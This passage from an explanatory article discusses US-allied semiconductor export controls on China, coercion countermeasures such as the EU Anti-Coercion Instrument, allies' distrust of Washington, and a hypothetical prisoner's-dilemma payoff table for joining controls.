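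Victor Cha, a former White House adviser on Asia, made a more specific proposal in the journal *International Security* in 2023. He found hundreds of goods that China buys mostly from countries it has put under pressure before. Under his proposal, those countries would announce in advance that if China cut off trade with one of them, they would all restrict exports of some of these goods to China.

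It is difficult to get companies to give up sales for someone else's benefit. In May 2023 China barred operators of important infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. Washington did not want Samsung and SK Hynix to replace Micron's lost sales, but the South Korean government left the decision to the companies.

Since December 2023, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed tariffs, limits on investment and other countermeasures against a country that uses trade to force a policy change. But the Commission can take four months to examine a case, and member states then have another eight weeks or more to decide whether it amounts to coercion. By contrast, carmakers were running short of Nexperia's chips within weeks. The instrument may still deter a long campaign of pressure. The EU can use it against the United States as well as China.

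### Doubts about Washington

An ally that gives up Chinese customers is relying on the United States to keep its rules in place for years. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says its reversals disrupt planning in countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. Park also thinks that disputes within the administration over Nvidia's sales to China have made the effort less credible.

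Some governments now treat dependence on the United States as a security risk. In May 2026, a month before joining Pax Silica, the Dutch government blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the country's system for logging in to public services. Gore-Langton reports that the government feared American law could be used to reach data held in the Netherlands. That January, President Trump had threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, because they opposed his demand for Greenland. He dropped the threat within days.

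In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 59% of Canadians named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, while large majorities in Japan and South Korea called it their most important ally. Many Japanese people distrust the American president but fear China more. Distrust is therefore more likely to weaken cooperation in Europe and Canada, where fewer people feel threatened by China.

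### The American reply

American critics say that allies complain about costs while profiting from American restraint. Atkinson and colleagues accuse allies of taking a "free ride" because their companies replace American exports to China. By their estimate, American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Atkinson and colleagues also say that many governments agree to controls and then ignore violations. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's growing sales to restricted Chinese companies are legal, but they give the critics' argument some support.

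They describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each gains more by selling while the others hold back. To see when this is right, suppose American and allied companies each sell China $10 billion of similar machines a year. If only the Americans stop, allied companies pick up half of the lost American sales, which raises their own to $15 billion, and China is delayed too little to matter. If both stop, the ally earns nothing from China but is safer.

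| | Ally that feels threatened | Ally that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Value it puts on being safer | $12 billion | $4 billion |
| Its gain if both countries sell | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Its gain if only the United States stops | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Payment or penalty needed to make it join | More than $3 billion | More than $11 billion |

The threatened ally is in a prisoner's dilemma. It prefers a joint control to unrestricted trade but is still tempted to let the United States act alone, so a modest payment or penalty is enough to bring it in. The other ally would rather have no controls at all, and Washington would have to cover nearly all of that ally's losses to get it to join. If each ally expects Chinese retaliation to do $2 billion of damage, the payment or penalty needed to bring it in rises by $2 billion.

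Atkinson and colleagues' argument therefore fits Japan better than Malaysia, and it fits the Netherlands better for EUV machines than for the older ones that also make chips for cars. They conclude that only the United States can bring the others together, by offering deals that force them to choose between the West and China. If Washington were willing to share evidence of how China's military uses the technology, it could make governments that do not feel threatened more willing to agree, at a lower cost than a subsidy or a sanction.
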